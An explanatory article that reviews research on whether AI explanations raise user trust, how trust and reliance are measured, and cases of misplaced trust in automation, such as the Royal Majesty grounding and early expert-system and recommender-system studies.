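# Do explanations make people trust AI, and when does misplaced trust do harm?

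## The claim, and how trust in AI is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. When software recommends refusing a loan, for example, it might also show the loan officer which figures in the application counted most against the applicant. A doctor might see which part of a scan led to the software's diagnosis. Interest in such tools grew in the 2010s, as machine-learning models became more accurate and harder to inspect. Engineers wanted to find faults in the models, and some scholars read European data-protection law as giving people a right to know how a program had reached a decision about them. Researchers also often argued that people would trust a system more if they could see the reasons for its outputs.

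In the introduction to *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) report that several researchers argue that "explanations have a positive effect on user trust" and that "inappropriate trust impairs the human machine interaction". For the first claim they cite four works, including a 2017 survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. For the second they cite a 2018 article by Alun Preece and the 2016 paper in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions. This view was common, but explanations never raised questionnaire scores in Papenmeier and colleagues' own experiment, which went against the first claim.

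The two halves also fit together less well than they seem to. Inappropriate trust includes too much trust. If explanations simply push trust up, they make matters worse for anyone who already trusts the system too much, and the second half of the sentence becomes an argument against explaining. The sentence recommends explanations only if they do something more specific than raise trust. At least three claims are in play:

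- Explanations raise people's trust in an AI system.
- Explanations make trust more accurate, so that people trust the system where it is right and doubt it where it is wrong.
- Explanations improve the decisions that a person and an AI system reach together.

Any of these can hold without the others. An explanation may reveal that a model judges photographs by their background, and people who then trust the model less are judging it more accurately. More accurate trust may not improve decisions, because a person can see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Decisions can also improve while trust becomes less accurate, as a simple calculation below shows.

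Kästner and colleagues (2021) named the first claim the "explainability-trust hypothesis". In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) surveyed the experiments and found that many researchers assume the hypothesis, openly or tacitly, although the results are mixed. They point out that an explanation can give a reason to accept an output or to reject it. Authors who write about explainability in general terms tend to focus on reasons to accept.

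### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on trust in AI starts from a definition written to explain why one person in a company trusts another. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not anyone can check on them. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody confides in him. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves so little at risk that the employee doesn't need to trust the colleague.

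Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from the qualities that lead to it, which they group under ability, benevolence and integrity. In their model, trust depends on how the trusting person perceives those qualities. AI researchers more often use "trustworthiness" to mean how far a system deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, applied the idea to autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Later researchers mainly adopted its distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is what the person does, such as following the machine's advice or overriding it. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and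 the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also separates the two, tying trust to accepting vulnerability and reliance to acting on advice.

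Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, where people rely on a system for a job it can't do. They call trust that falls short of those capabilities distrust, which can lead to disuse, where people reject a system that could do the job. If a user knows that an AI is right 80% of the time and trusts every answer to that same degree, the user is well calibrated overall but can't tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it follows the particular function or moment. AI researchers who hope that explanations will produce "appropriate trust" usually mean this case-by-case matching.

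Lee and See's account also gives a reason to expect explanations to affect trust. People base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it), and an explanation gives information about process. Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms also seem capable of achieving their goals. Seeing a bad process clearly ought to lower trust, so the theory doesn't imply that explanations always raise it.

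### What people see when an AI explains

Researchers use the word "explanation" for almost anything shown beside an output as a reason for it. For example, Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a program that labelled each review. The program highlighted the words that had influenced its label, using colour to show the direction and strength of each word's influence. A different program might show three similar reviews with their true labels. A third might give written reasons, such as "The praise is very general, and the writer never describes the room."

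Language models have added another kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. For the hotel review, the trace could be several paragraphs that go through the suspicious phrases, consider whether a real guest was simply delighted, and end with a label. Chatbots show the trace in full or as a summary.

None of these formats guarantees fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. The fidelity of a highlighting method can be tested. Papenmeier and colleagues cut each text down to its highlighted words, ran the model again and checked whether it gave the same label. Written reasons are harder to check, and people may not try. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which readers of long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking the facts and logic.

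### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 measured trust explicitly, 41 of them using self-reports. Schemmer and colleagues had participants use a seven-point scale to rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Papenmeier and colleagues used Moritz Körber's questionnaire, which has 19 statements about the system's reliability and predictability, the engineers behind it, and the respondent's familiarity with automation and general readiness to trust.

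Both scales average in some items that an explanation could hardly affect. Someone who sees highlighted words in a hotel review learns little about whether a program has anyone's interests at heart, and Mayer and colleagues treat a person's general readiness to trust as a stable trait. The average might therefore stay flat even if the items that matter change slightly. A longer questionnaire also seems to add less than one would think. When *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* repeated part of an experiment, a single question with answers from 0 to 100 gave the same pattern of results as a standard questionnaire.

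Questionnaires provide evidence on whether explanations raise trust. To find out whether people trust the right answers, researchers have to know when the AI was right and observe what people did. Questionnaire scores are loosely related to behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425.

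Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures and found little consensus about which to use. Eight of the experiments reported agreement, the share of decisions in which the person's answer matches the AI's. Agreement is easy to count but hard to interpret, because a person's answers can match the AI's without being influenced by them. For example, someone who never looks at the advice might get 90 of 100 yes/no questions right, while the AI gets 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, they will still agree on about 74 questions.

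Switching is a closer measure of the AI's influence. The person answers first, then sees the advice, and researchers count how often the answer changes. Eight experiments reported this too. Because a switch can be for better or worse, Papenmeier and colleagues counted only changes towards the AI's label and away from the truth as a sign of trust. But with an AI that was right 97% of the time, such a change was possible for only about one text in a set of 15, so the score is noisy.

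Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured overreliance, following the AI when it is wrong, and eight measured underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually express these as rates: the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the share of right advice that they reject. Definitions of the terms vary, so two experiments can both report "overreliance" but count different events. Suppose a person mistakes a fake review for a genuine one, the AI makes the same mistake, and the person keeps their answer. Under the most traditional scheme in Raees and Papangelis's review, this counts as overreliance, although the advice didn't change the answer. Schemmer and colleagues would not count it, because they apply the term only to people who start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. Other researchers define overreliance as accepting a larger share of the advice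 than the share that is right.

### Two ratios for good and bad influence

Schemmer and colleagues wanted a measure that separates the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, because it's impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They calculate two ratios from the other four.

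*Relative AI reliance* = initial errors that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all initial errors that meet right advice

*Relative self-reliance* = right initial answers that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all right initial answers that meet wrong advice

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who never follows it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Researchers can therefore tell when a change has only made people more compliant, because the first ratio rises while the second falls.

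In their experiment, 199 people each judged 16 hotel reviews. Half saw only the advice, and half also saw highlighted words. Those who saw only the advice switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30% of the time (the first ratio), compared with 39% for those who also saw highlighting. The second ratio hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting helped people accept right advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice. The result is fragile because the rise in the first ratio was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and with groups of this size the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in the second. Average reported trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so people accepted more of the right advice without reporting more trust. Each correct answer earned 12 cents, a stake so small that it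 might not count as vulnerability for Mayer and colleagues.

Later experiments found more of a trade-off between the two ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar cases raised the first ratio compared with explanations that highlighted features, and lowered the second compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the drop in the second ratio could be anywhere from 1 to about 25 percentage points. Trust itself may involve the same trade-off. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the system more were better at accepting correct advice and worse at rejecting wrong advice.

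Both ratios need that first unaided answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that in much real work people never give one, because the recommendation is already on the screen when they open the file. People may also cling to an answer they have already given, which could partly explain why the first ratio was so low among the hotel-review judges.

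### When more acceptance helps and when it hurts

When people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, Schoeffer and colleagues add the number of times people accept correct advice to the number of times they override wrong advice. In a yes/no decision, this sum equals the number of correct decisions, because those are the only two ways to be right.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes/no cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, a person accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. The table shows the results for this AI and, at the same acceptance rates, for one that is right in only 50 cases.

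| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 cases, no explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| AI right in 80 cases, explanations | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |
| AI right in 50 cases, no explanations | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65 |
| AI right in 50 cases, explanations | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 |

With the better AI, explanations raise the score from 74 to 78 because the person accepts more of its advice, both right and wrong, and the AI is usually right. But the person has become worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20, and overreliance has risen from 50% to 70%. An experimenter who looked only at correct decisions would miss this and call the explanations a success.

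Without explanations, the person in the example accepts 74 pieces of advice, and with explanations 86. Accepting 74 at random would give about 64 correct decisions, and accepting 86 at random about 72. The increase in acceptance alone is therefore worth about 7 correct decisions, but the person gains only 4 because their poorer judgement of the advice cancels out the rest.

Even the improved score of 78 is below the 80 that the AI would get alone. With explanations, the person corrects 6 of the AI's mistakes but introduces 8 new ones by overriding right advice. To beat the AI, they would have to correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Few of the usual measures show whether a pair has achieved this, since agreement, switching and trust scores can all rise without it.

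With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour lowers the score from 65 to 60. The explanations and the person are the same in both halves of the table. With explanations, the person answers correctly in an extra 10% of the cases where the AI is right and incorrectly in an extra 20% of the cases where it is wrong, so explanations raise the score only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

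The mix of right and wrong advice in an experiment therefore matters, and experimenters often choose it themselves. The hotel-review program was right about 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also makes the final scores a poor guide to how people would do with the program at its normal accuracy.

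*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) contains a small instance of the same problem. Written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

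## Accidents and experiments with automation before machine learning

People worried about misplaced trust in machines long before AI systems gave explanations. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied pilots, ships' officers and factory operators whose job had changed from controlling a process to watching a machine control it. Some let a faulty machine run unchecked, as in Lee and See's example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, while others refused to use machines that worked, as in their example of paper mills.

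### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles from there, in a deep-water shipping lane. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage from the ship's records and the crew's testimony. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

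The cable between the GPS receiver and its antenna, which ran across a roof where crew members sometimes walked, came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current. Over the next 33 hours or so, the wind and sea pushed the ship west-south-west of its route.

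The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then displaying SOL, meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and these letters were much smaller than the position figures. The installer had not connected the louder external alarm that the receiver could trigger. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check that flag. A radar map on the main console continued to show the ship on its planned route.

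The officers relied on a different alarm, which could not detect this fault. The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from its estimate by more than 200 metres. This check worked while the GPS position came from satellites. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly as the ship drifted.

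The officers had other ways to find their position. The ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and did not use it to check whether the GPS was working. The captain had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the figures from the GPS, so the paper chart matched the screen and did not provide an independent check.

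At about 18:45 on the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking it by eye. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance, but the target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had because, he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and the second officer again did nothing. He had set the only radar in use to a range of 6 miles, but a range of 12 miles would have shown the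 island.

At about 22:20 the ship swerved. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. Tugs pulled it free the following evening.

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, design faults in the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. It recommended that navigation systems compare positions from independent receivers, and that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them. The autopilot's manufacturer changed how its systems handled position data.

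The investigators inferred the officers' trust from their testimony and conduct, without a questionnaire. Bad training and an awkwardly placed display could have produced much of the same behaviour in people who trusted the GPS less. The officers also had reason to trust the system, which according to the NTSB had been reliable for three and a half years. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity, because it was based on the system's long record and did not adjust to a change on this voyage.

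The letters DR were also the closest thing on the bridge to an explanation, since they showed how the receiver had produced the position. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them during their watches. The letters were in small type in another room, and information about a machine's process can't correct people's trust if they don't see it.

### Automation bias

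To explain why the officers discounted the lights and the missing buoy, the NTSB pointed to how convincing the map was and cited research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias can lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine hasn't alerted them, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine despite contradictory evidence. The officers made both kinds of error. They missed the switch to dead reckoning because the loud alarm did not sound, and the second officer kept to the displayed route after the lookouts had reported lights that did not belong there.

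In an accident, it is hard to tell how much the machine's output changed a person's judgement, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Experimenters can find out by testing the same people with and without the machine. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, first alone and later with a simulated face-recognition system that was wrong on two of the pairs they saw. The 130 people who said they trusted the system averaged 1.06 correct answers on those two pairs, compared with 1.33 for the 30 who did not trust it. On comparable pairs without the system's answers, the groups had scored almost the same, 1.55 and 1.57.

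Even the people who distrusted the system did worse when they saw its wrong answers, so distrust protected them only partly. The difference between the groups is tentative (p = 0.044), because there were only two errors per person and 30 people in the smaller group.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, and Lee and See later adopted both terms. Parasuraman and Riley warned that misuse can lead to biased decisions and poor monitoring, and listed workload and the machine's reliability among the influences on how well people monitor it. They also wrote that trust, workload and risk influence whether people use automation, but that large differences between individuals make its use hard to predict.

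False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate alarm can produce many of them if the danger is rare. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous hours and 1% of safe ones. In 10,000 hours, it will sound about 10 times when there is danger and about 100 times when there is none. An operator who suspects a false alarm will therefore be right about ten times out of eleven. Designers who consider an alarm's accuracy but not how often the danger occurs can build one that people learn to ignore.

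The Royal Majesty had a depth alarm that was supposed to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In harbour it would have sounded continuously, so the crew normally set it to 0 metres there. After the accident, the NTSB found it still set to 0, which had made it useless as a warning. The ship had crossed several places shallow enough to set off the alarm at its normal setting, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before it ran aground.

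It made sense to turn the alarm down in harbour, and the crew may have left it down at sea out of forgetfulness more than distrust. The letters SOL and DR are a better example of people learning to ignore a warning. They had appeared many times before, when buildings or the ship's structure blocked the satellite signal, and the problem usually cleared within minutes. The NTSB suggested that the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. If so, this disuse of a warning contributed to the officers' misuse of the autopilot.

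The paper mills are a plainer case of people rejecting a machine. Lee and See describe operators who would not use automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Disuse like this rarely leads to an official inquiry because the loss is an improvement that never happens, so it is easy to underestimate compared with a ship running aground.

### Camouflaged soldiers

Accidents and workplace studies can't show what an explanation would have changed. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues tested this in experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, describes the design. In three experiments, 219 students looked at 200 slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid, which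 the experimenters called a "contrast detector", gave its own answer. The aid was simulated, so the experimenters could choose how often it was wrong.

The instructions described how the detector supposedly worked and warned that it made mistakes. Students rated their trust in it before the first slide and again after the last. In the second experiment, the detector made either half or twice as many errors as students had made in the first. A bar graph showed a running record of the detector's errors and the student's own. In the third experiment, students saw the detector's overall record after the first 100 slides.

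At the start, students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. Afterwards, they rated an accurate aid as more trustworthy than an inaccurate one. But once they had seen the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even the accurate one and relied more on themselves, although the instructions had told them to expect mistakes. This disuse could lead to more errors. If a student working alone would misjudge 40 of the 200 slides, the more accurate aid would misjudge 20, so a student who ignored it would make 20 more errors than one who always followed it.

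This changed when some students read an explanation of why the aid might err, which was that the shading from a tree can look like a human figure. They trusted and relied on the aid more than students who had not read the explanation. Dzindolet and colleagues report that this happened "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The extra trust helped to correct an overreaction when the aid was accurate, but it had no such justification when the aid was inaccurate. In the example above, the worse aid would misjudge 80 slides, twice as many as the student. The sentence about trees could be true of both aids, because it gives the cause of their mistakes but not their frequency. It may have made the errors seem understandable, and so less like signs of a bad machine.

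Students could have used the same sentence to trust the aid more selectively. If tree shade causes false sightings, it makes sense to doubt the aid when it reports a soldier among trees and to trust it more on open ground. The students rated the aid only as a whole, so their ratings could not show whether anyone did this.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a later experiment with a similar target-recognition aid, in which some participants learned how often the aid raised false alarms. This also increased trust, and by the end participants trusted an aid with many false alarms no less than one with few. Equal trust was reasonable because the experimenters had balanced false alarms against missed targets to keep overall reliability the same. It was not reasonable for Dzindolet and colleagues' two aids.

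### What carries over to AI advice

People also lose trust in AI after seeing it make mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), people received image classifications from a mock-up AI whose advice got worse and then improved. Their trust fell and did not return to its original level. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes clinicians whose trust dropped sharply after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. It also found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and others dismissed alerts, the two failings Parasuraman and Riley described.

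The ship is a less exact model for AI advice. Its officers were supervising a machine that steered continuously, and they did not have to make a new decision until something looked wrong. A doctor reading an AI's suggested diagnosis has to accept or reject it, so the advice gets at least a moment's attention. But the officers could easily check the GPS against Loran-C and the buoys, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law may have no quick way to check the answer. The GPS fault also had a definite start, which the receiver detected and reported with the letters DR. A language model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, with no such warning.

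Dzindolet and colleagues' explanation also differed from most AI explanations. It was a general warning about why the aid might fail, yet it raised trust. AI explanations more often give reasons for accepting a particular answer, which seems even more likely to make people accept it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues later found that such explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice as well as right. The students could also check a slide for trees, whereas people who read highlighted words or a written argument often can't check the explanation's fidelity.

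## The evidence behind Biran and Cotton's 2017 survey

Biran and Cotton (2017) presented *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, a survey of other people's research, at a workshop on explainable AI. Papenmeier and colleagues cite it for the claim that explanations raise trust, but it reports no new experiments, so the evidence must come from earlier studies. Researchers had been testing explanations on people since the 1980s, first with programs that gave expert advice and later with film, book and music recommendations. They measured satisfaction and acceptance more often than trust.

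The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* lists the survey's contributions, which include an overview of explanation in AI and related fields, a distinction between models that machines can interpret and models that people can, and a distinction between explanation and justification. The list includes no finding about trust. The review also quotes Biran and Cotton's argument that justifying decisions will become more important because models have become more complex and harder to interpret, people use them for more tasks, and people let them make more decisions on their own. All of this could be true even if explanations had no effect on trust.

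### Explaining a model and justifying a prediction

Biran and Cotton distinguish explanations, which describe how a system reached its output, from justifications, which give people reasons to think the output is good but need not describe how the system reached it. Most experimenters call both "explanations."

Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s, shows the difference between explaining a conclusion and justifying it. It was an expert system, meaning that it applied if-then rules taken from specialists, and it advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Under one rule, if a patient with an infection lived in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection might be fungal. Mycin could explain its conclusion by showing a doctor that it had used this rule, but it could not justify the rule, because its model of disease didn't include how living in the valley could lead to an infection.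 A doctor who knew about the fungus in the valley's soil could supply the justification, but anyone else had to trust the rule without one.

A justification can also come without an explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of a program that tells users it was built with input from the country's best physicians. This might persuade people to adopt the program, but they would learn nothing about its strengths or weaknesses, so they could trust it more without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

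*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) argues that machine learning made the distinction matter more. Showing the rules and the facts of the case was often enough with a rule-based system, because a user who understood them could decide whether the conclusion was sound. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of numerical weights, and a doctor or banker could see them all and still not know whether to believe the prediction. Biran and McKeown think showing nothing is even worse, so they wrote a program that describes the evidence for a prediction in ordinary language.

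### Written justifications put to the test

The program works with linear models, which multiply each feature of a case by a coefficient and add up the results. It calculates two numbers for each feature:

*Effect* = coefficient × the feature's value in this case

*Importance* = coefficient × the feature's average value in training cases of the predicted class

A feature's effect is what it contributed to a particular prediction, and its importance is what it usually contributes to predictions of that kind. Suppose a model uses only two features to predict that a house will sell within a month.

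| Feature | Coefficient | Average among quick sales | Importance | This house | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewings in the first week | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Garden size in square metres | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 200 | 4.0 |

The program then sorts these numbers into high and low. It finds the smallest set of features that together account for more than 75% of the total importance. In this example, viewings alone are enough, since they account for 4.0 of the total 4.4. The program sets the cut-off halfway between the least important feature in the set and the most important one outside it, which gives 2.2 here. It applies the same cut-off to the effects.

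Viewings have high importance but a low effect, so the program labels them "missing evidence". The garden has low importance but a high effect, so it is "exceptional evidence". Other labels cover ordinary evidence and features that counted against the prediction but were outweighed. The program leaves out features that are low on both measures and describes the rest with sentence templates, which have five paraphrases for each label. It also adds sentences explaining in plain language why a feature might matter.

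The seller of this house would learn that the model expects a quick sale because of the large garden, even though hardly anyone has come to look. That could reasonably lower the seller's trust in the prediction. Biran and McKeown say exceptional evidence can be read as a sign that the prediction is dubious or as a rare but solid cause. They include counter-evidence because it may give people a reason to mistrust the prediction.

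The program derives these texts from the model's own coefficients, so they also give some information about how the model reached its output and are not pure justifications in Biran and Cotton's sense. For a more complex model, such as a neural network, Biran and McKeown suggest first building a simple linear model that approximates it near the case in question, for example with LIME. The text can then be no more faithful to the complex model than that approximation is.

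Biran and McKeown tested the justifications in an experiment where people judged whether predictions were accurate. The justifications significantly improved both these judgements and people's satisfaction. The improved judgements support the idea that explanations can make trust more accurate. They do not show that trust rose, since people can judge predictions better while believing fewer of them.

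Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 60 are right. Without justifications, a person believes 52 of the right predictions and 28 of the 40 wrong ones, and so judges 64 correctly. With justifications, the person believes 55 of the right ones and only 10 of the wrong ones, and so judges 85 correctly. An experimenter who measured trust by the number of predictions believed would correctly conclude that the justifications had reduced it, since that number fell from 80 to 65, but the person would be much better off.

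The satisfaction result is an even less direct measure of trust, because it concerns satisfaction with the justification, not the model. A reader may be satisfied with a clear justification that shows the prediction is bad. Biran and McKeown describe their aim as helping people who cannot justify their trust in a prediction, which is different from persuading them to trust it more.

### What doctors wanted from expert systems

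The belief that explanations win trust comes in large part from medical expert systems. In 1988, Johanna Moore and William Swartout cited a ranking of 15 abilities that doctors wanted in a diagnostic program. Explaining its decisions ranked first, and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked fourteenth. Researchers also reported that doctors ignored advice given without reasons.

The ranking records what doctors said they wanted, so it cannot show how they would have treated a program that gave them explanations. It also makes sense that doctors ranked perfect accuracy low if they expected to check the advice, since explanations make advice easier to check.

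The poor uptake of these programs also isn't good evidence that missing explanations reduced trust in them. Mycin could explain its reasoning in readable English, but doctors still did not adopt it. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the main obstacles between 1975 and 1980 were practical. Clinics and wards had no computer terminals, staff would have had to type in each patient's data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes. Doctors would have faced much the same obstacles even if they had trusted Mycin completely.

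Many early explanations were also flawed because they only restated the program's rules, including some that the program needed in order to run but that meant little to a doctor. Moore and Swartout used the term "recap as explanation" myth for the belief that restating the rules was enough. They wanted programs that could rephrase an explanation or answer a follow-up question, taking into account what the user already knew.

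In a controlled experiment in 1987, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked participants to find out which factory was polluting a river by choosing which pollutants to test for. A computer recommended tests based on probability calculations, and people had written the explanations for its recommendations. Some participants received a general explanation, while others could ask "why?" about individual recommendations. Some also had to explain the choices aloud in their own words.

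Participants who explained aloud did better than those who had to talk through the task but received no explanation. Those who could ask "why?", or who combined an explanation with talking, also kept their advantage in later rounds without the computer's help, so the explanations had taught them something about the task. This result favors explanations, but it is evidence about learning rather than trust. Someone who has learned to choose the tests may need to trust the computer less.

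### Recommending films, books and art

Researchers found it easier to test explanations in recommender systems, which already had many users and gave advice that carried little risk. Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl published the best-known early study, *Explaining collaborative filtering recommendations*, in 2000. They used MovieLens, a website that recommends films by finding users with similar tastes, called neighbours. They asked 78 users to imagine a free evening at the cinema and showed them 21 recommendations, each with a different kind of explanation. Users rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see each film.

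The most persuasive explanation, with an average score of 5.25, was a bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, neutral and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right for the user in the past came second, with 5.19. Recommendations with no explanation scored about 4.5. A detailed description of how the system worked scored only slightly higher, at 4.64, and a complex graph of the neighbours' ratings and similarity scored lower, at 4.36.

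Biran and Cotton's distinction fits these results well. The statement about past performance is a justification that doesn't explain how MovieLens chose the film, and it scored far higher than the description of the process. But the scores measure a hypothetical intention to see a film. Biran and McKeown cite the study as a measurement of satisfaction, and a later writer could easily present the same scores as evidence about trust. An intention to follow advice is closer to what Lee and See call reliance. Since nobody went to the cinema as part of this test, the scores can't show whether the persuasive explanations led people to films they enjoyed.

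Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney looked at that problem in 2005, in *Explaining recommendations*. They had 34 people rate recommended books twice, first from the explanation alone and then after learning about the book itself. If an explanation is informative, the two ratings should be close. Explanations based on neighbours' ratings led people to expect too much of the books, while explanations based on a book's content gave them a better idea of what they would think of it. The chart that made people most willing to accept a recommendation in Herlocker and colleagues' study was also based on neighbours' ratings, the kind of explanation that led people to overestimate books in this one.

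*The role of transparency in recommender systems* (2002) came closer to measuring trust. Rashmi Sinha and Kirsten Swearingen had 12 people try five music recommenders. People felt more confident in recommendations when they thought they understood why the system had made them. But the comparison relied on each listener's own sense of what was transparent. Someone who is recommended a song by a favourite band will probably find the reason obvious and feel confident of liking it, whether or not the system explains anything.

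In *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender* (2008), Henriette Cramer and colleagues assigned each of 60 people to one of three versions of a program that recommended artworks. One version gave only the recommendations, another explained why it had chosen each work, and the third showed how certain it was. People accepted more of the recommendations when the program explained its choices, but they did not trust the program more. Showing its certainty changed neither acceptance nor trust.

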